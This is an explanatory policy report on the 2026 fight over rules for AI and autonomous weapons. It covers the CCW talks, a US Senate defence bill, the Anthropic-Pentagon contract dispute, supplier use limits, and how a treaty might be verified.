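*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It is a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the result. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main verbs and nouns were in square brackets beside weaker alternatives. On Friday, the treaty's supporters accepted first a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected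 to both, and both were gone by half past three.

The parties agreed that experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The experts will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. Any state that opposes their recommendation can again block agreement.

Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate is more serious than deleting "negotiate". The phrase would have specified what kind of rules the instrument had to contain. Without it, a state can propose a list of good practices and say that it has fulfilled the mandate. Losing "negotiate" may matter less than it seems, because the same diplomats will spend two years debating a text either way.

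The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. This is a fair defence of what a president could achieve in those talks. The previous mandate was only for "elements of an instrument", whereas the new one is for the instrument itself, and the countries that build the most advanced weapons remain in the talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the agreement but admitted that the glass was half empty as well as half full, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

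Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, backed negotiations in September. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and the difference does not show that 22 governments changed their minds in ten weeks. Both counts show broad support, but they weight all states equally, regardless of how many drones each has or makes.

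### Routes around the veto

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, could open negotiations itself. It has already called on CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". A group of willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

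Such a treaty could have much stronger wording, because states that opposed it would stay away. Its supporters hope it would still influence those states, since companies, banks and allies may avoid a weapon that most countries have banned. The mine treaty shows how this hope can fail, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. Finland and Latvia have since hosted NATO's drone-defence experiments, and neither is likely to accept strict limits on autonomous weapons while Russia rejects such limits.

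Russia says that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, an understandable view given its veto in the present one. But a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons on a large scale. It would still affect coalition exercises, where the strictest participant can often set the rules.

Voluntary declarations are easier to obtain, but support for them has also fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor.

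Campaigners also appeal to public opinion. An Ipsos survey for Stop Killer Robots in 28 countries found in late 2020 that 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. These views may be less firm than they appear. In an American survey experiment that Horowitz published in 2016, people became more willing to develop such weapons when they heard that other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. A government facing an armed neighbour would probably make both arguments to its voters.

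### A statute for the Pentagon

The United States could bind its own forces without waiting for Russia. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them.

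The draft keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains more of what it means. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control in an emergency. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The existing senior review would become a legal requirement, and the department could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

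The record-keeping rules are the most useful for judging whether oversight works. After an incident like the Patriot shootings, investigators could see what the software showed the crew. A near-miss register could also reveal a fault that appears once in several hundred flights before it kills somebody. The supervision rule is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it could exclude a munition designed to continue after jamming cuts its link. The present directive permits such a munition if officials approve it. The same committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it may have intended a looser rule.

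The strongest argument for leaving the matter to policy is that the Pentagon can change policy quickly when an enemy finds a new way to jam or deceive its weapons, while Congress may need a year to amend a statute. But officials can remove an inconvenient safeguard just as quickly, and the people who want the weapon soonest may be the ones who decide. A sensible division would put requirements for supervision, testing and record-keeping in the statute and leave technical thresholds to the Pentagon.

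On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a draft closer to the Pentagon's preference. It would require the department to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but would leave most of the content to officials. That summer, the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass. The House and Senate have to agree on a single text before any of the rules can become law.

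### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude already ran on classified networks, refused to give up two limits in its contract, which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a company could not dictate how the military used what it bought.

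On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage American systems. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic sued in March. The government relied on a memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" during operations. MINT Research (2026), an AI ethics research group, notes that the memo provided the government's entire rationale and came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case in California, found nothing in the record to explain how such interference would technically work. The government did not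 rebut statements by Anthropic's staff that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down.

On 26 March Lin ordered the government to suspend the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute. This left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided whether a supplier may restrict military use. The Pentagon had other models available, and by June Maven was running a version of Grok, according to the court filings about the war with Iran.

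### Whether a supplier should set limits

A supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, sets a maximum load, and a pilot who exceeds it ignores expert advice. Amodei's argument about reliability is similar. If a model misidentifies people too often to choose targets, the company that trained it has good reason to prohibit that use in the contract, particularly when no statute does.

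The ban on domestic surveillance is different, because a model might do that job very well. The company is making a political judgment about what its customer ought to do. The Pentagon can fairly object that voters elect a government to make such judgments and cannot vote out a chief executive. Suppliers' conditions would also be hard to apply in practice. If models from five suppliers contributed to one list of targets, each under its own conditions, an officer would have to know which model had ranked each target before deciding what to do with it.

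These objections support clear terms that both sides settle before a sale. They give less support to punishing a company that declines the terms, since a government that dislikes a limit can buy elsewhere. Michael's fear of interference during an operation would be a strong reason to exclude a supplier that could interfere, but the government did not show that the supplier could. However, a company that cannot reach its model on a classified network probably cannot see how officers use it either, which weakens the contract because the company must trust the customer to respect the limits.

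The wording of such limits leaves further gaps. OpenAI's agreement contains the line "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* considers weak because nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is. Suppose a model nominates 80 targets an hour to an officer who has 45 seconds for each and approves almost all of them. The usual definitions would not class this as an autonomous weapon, so neither OpenAI's limit nor Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would apply. To protect human judgment in this case, a clause would have to set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per officer, and only the armed force could check that its staff complied.

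### Could anyone verify a treaty?

Governments that distrust one another usually want to verify a weapons treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos and take samples at a chemical plant, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that makes one of them wait for human approval. A crew could change that setting after the inspectors left. Software is also easy to spread, and Swissinfo points out that people can email it or publish it as open source.

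Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the software. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft provided for no inspections. It asked each state to investigate its own incidents and encouraged states to share their legal review practices.

Some rules would still be easier to check than others. If a treaty required every munition to accept an abort command, inspectors could pick one from a depot, confirm that it had a receiver and watch an operator stop it in flight. That test would not confirm that a crew would have time to send the command in war, or that a weapon would not attack people.

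Exercise records could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a state hands over the logs of 400 engagements, and inspectors choose 40 at random. If 40 of the 400 lacked operator approval, the inspectors have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only four lacked approval, the chance falls to about 34%. These figures assume that the state handed over every log and altered none. An operator may also have approved an engagement without looking at the target, so the inspectors would need to know how many planted false targets the same crew rejected.

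Even an accurate record describes only the software that ran that day. To check whether weapons in service run the same software, inspectors could use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software that changes whenever the software does. They could note the hash at the exercise and later compare it with one from a weapon in a depot. This might satisfy Türkiye, because inspectors would not have to read the software. They would need trustworthy equipment to compute the hash, because a weapon could be programmed to report the old one. The method would also be awkward for forces that update their drones every week, since each update would need a new test and a new hash.

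Allies could adopt a shared test without waiting for a treaty. NATO members could add one to their draft standard for controlling uncrewed vessels and share the results. The test could include a fixed number of false targets, a fixed time for each decision and jamming at an unannounced time. The UN's disarmament research institute has compiled scenarios of autonomous weapons in combat, with legal questions for each, and used them in workshops during the September talks (UNODA, 2026). Test staff could turn some of these into exercises. A research report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also listed by UNODA, identifies procurement as the stage when armed forces specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer could therefore make payment conditional on passing the shared test.

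Such a test would suit allies much better than rivals. A British crew that might operate an American munition wants to know its faults, and the Americans have reason to reveal them, because they could lose access to a British base after an accident. Russia and Ukraine have no such interest in each other's results. States have complied with some weapons bans without inspections, including the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, but those lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not. If last-stage guidance makes drones as effective as the estimate from Ukraine suggests, a state that complied while its enemy cheated would be at a far greater disadvantage than under the laser ban.
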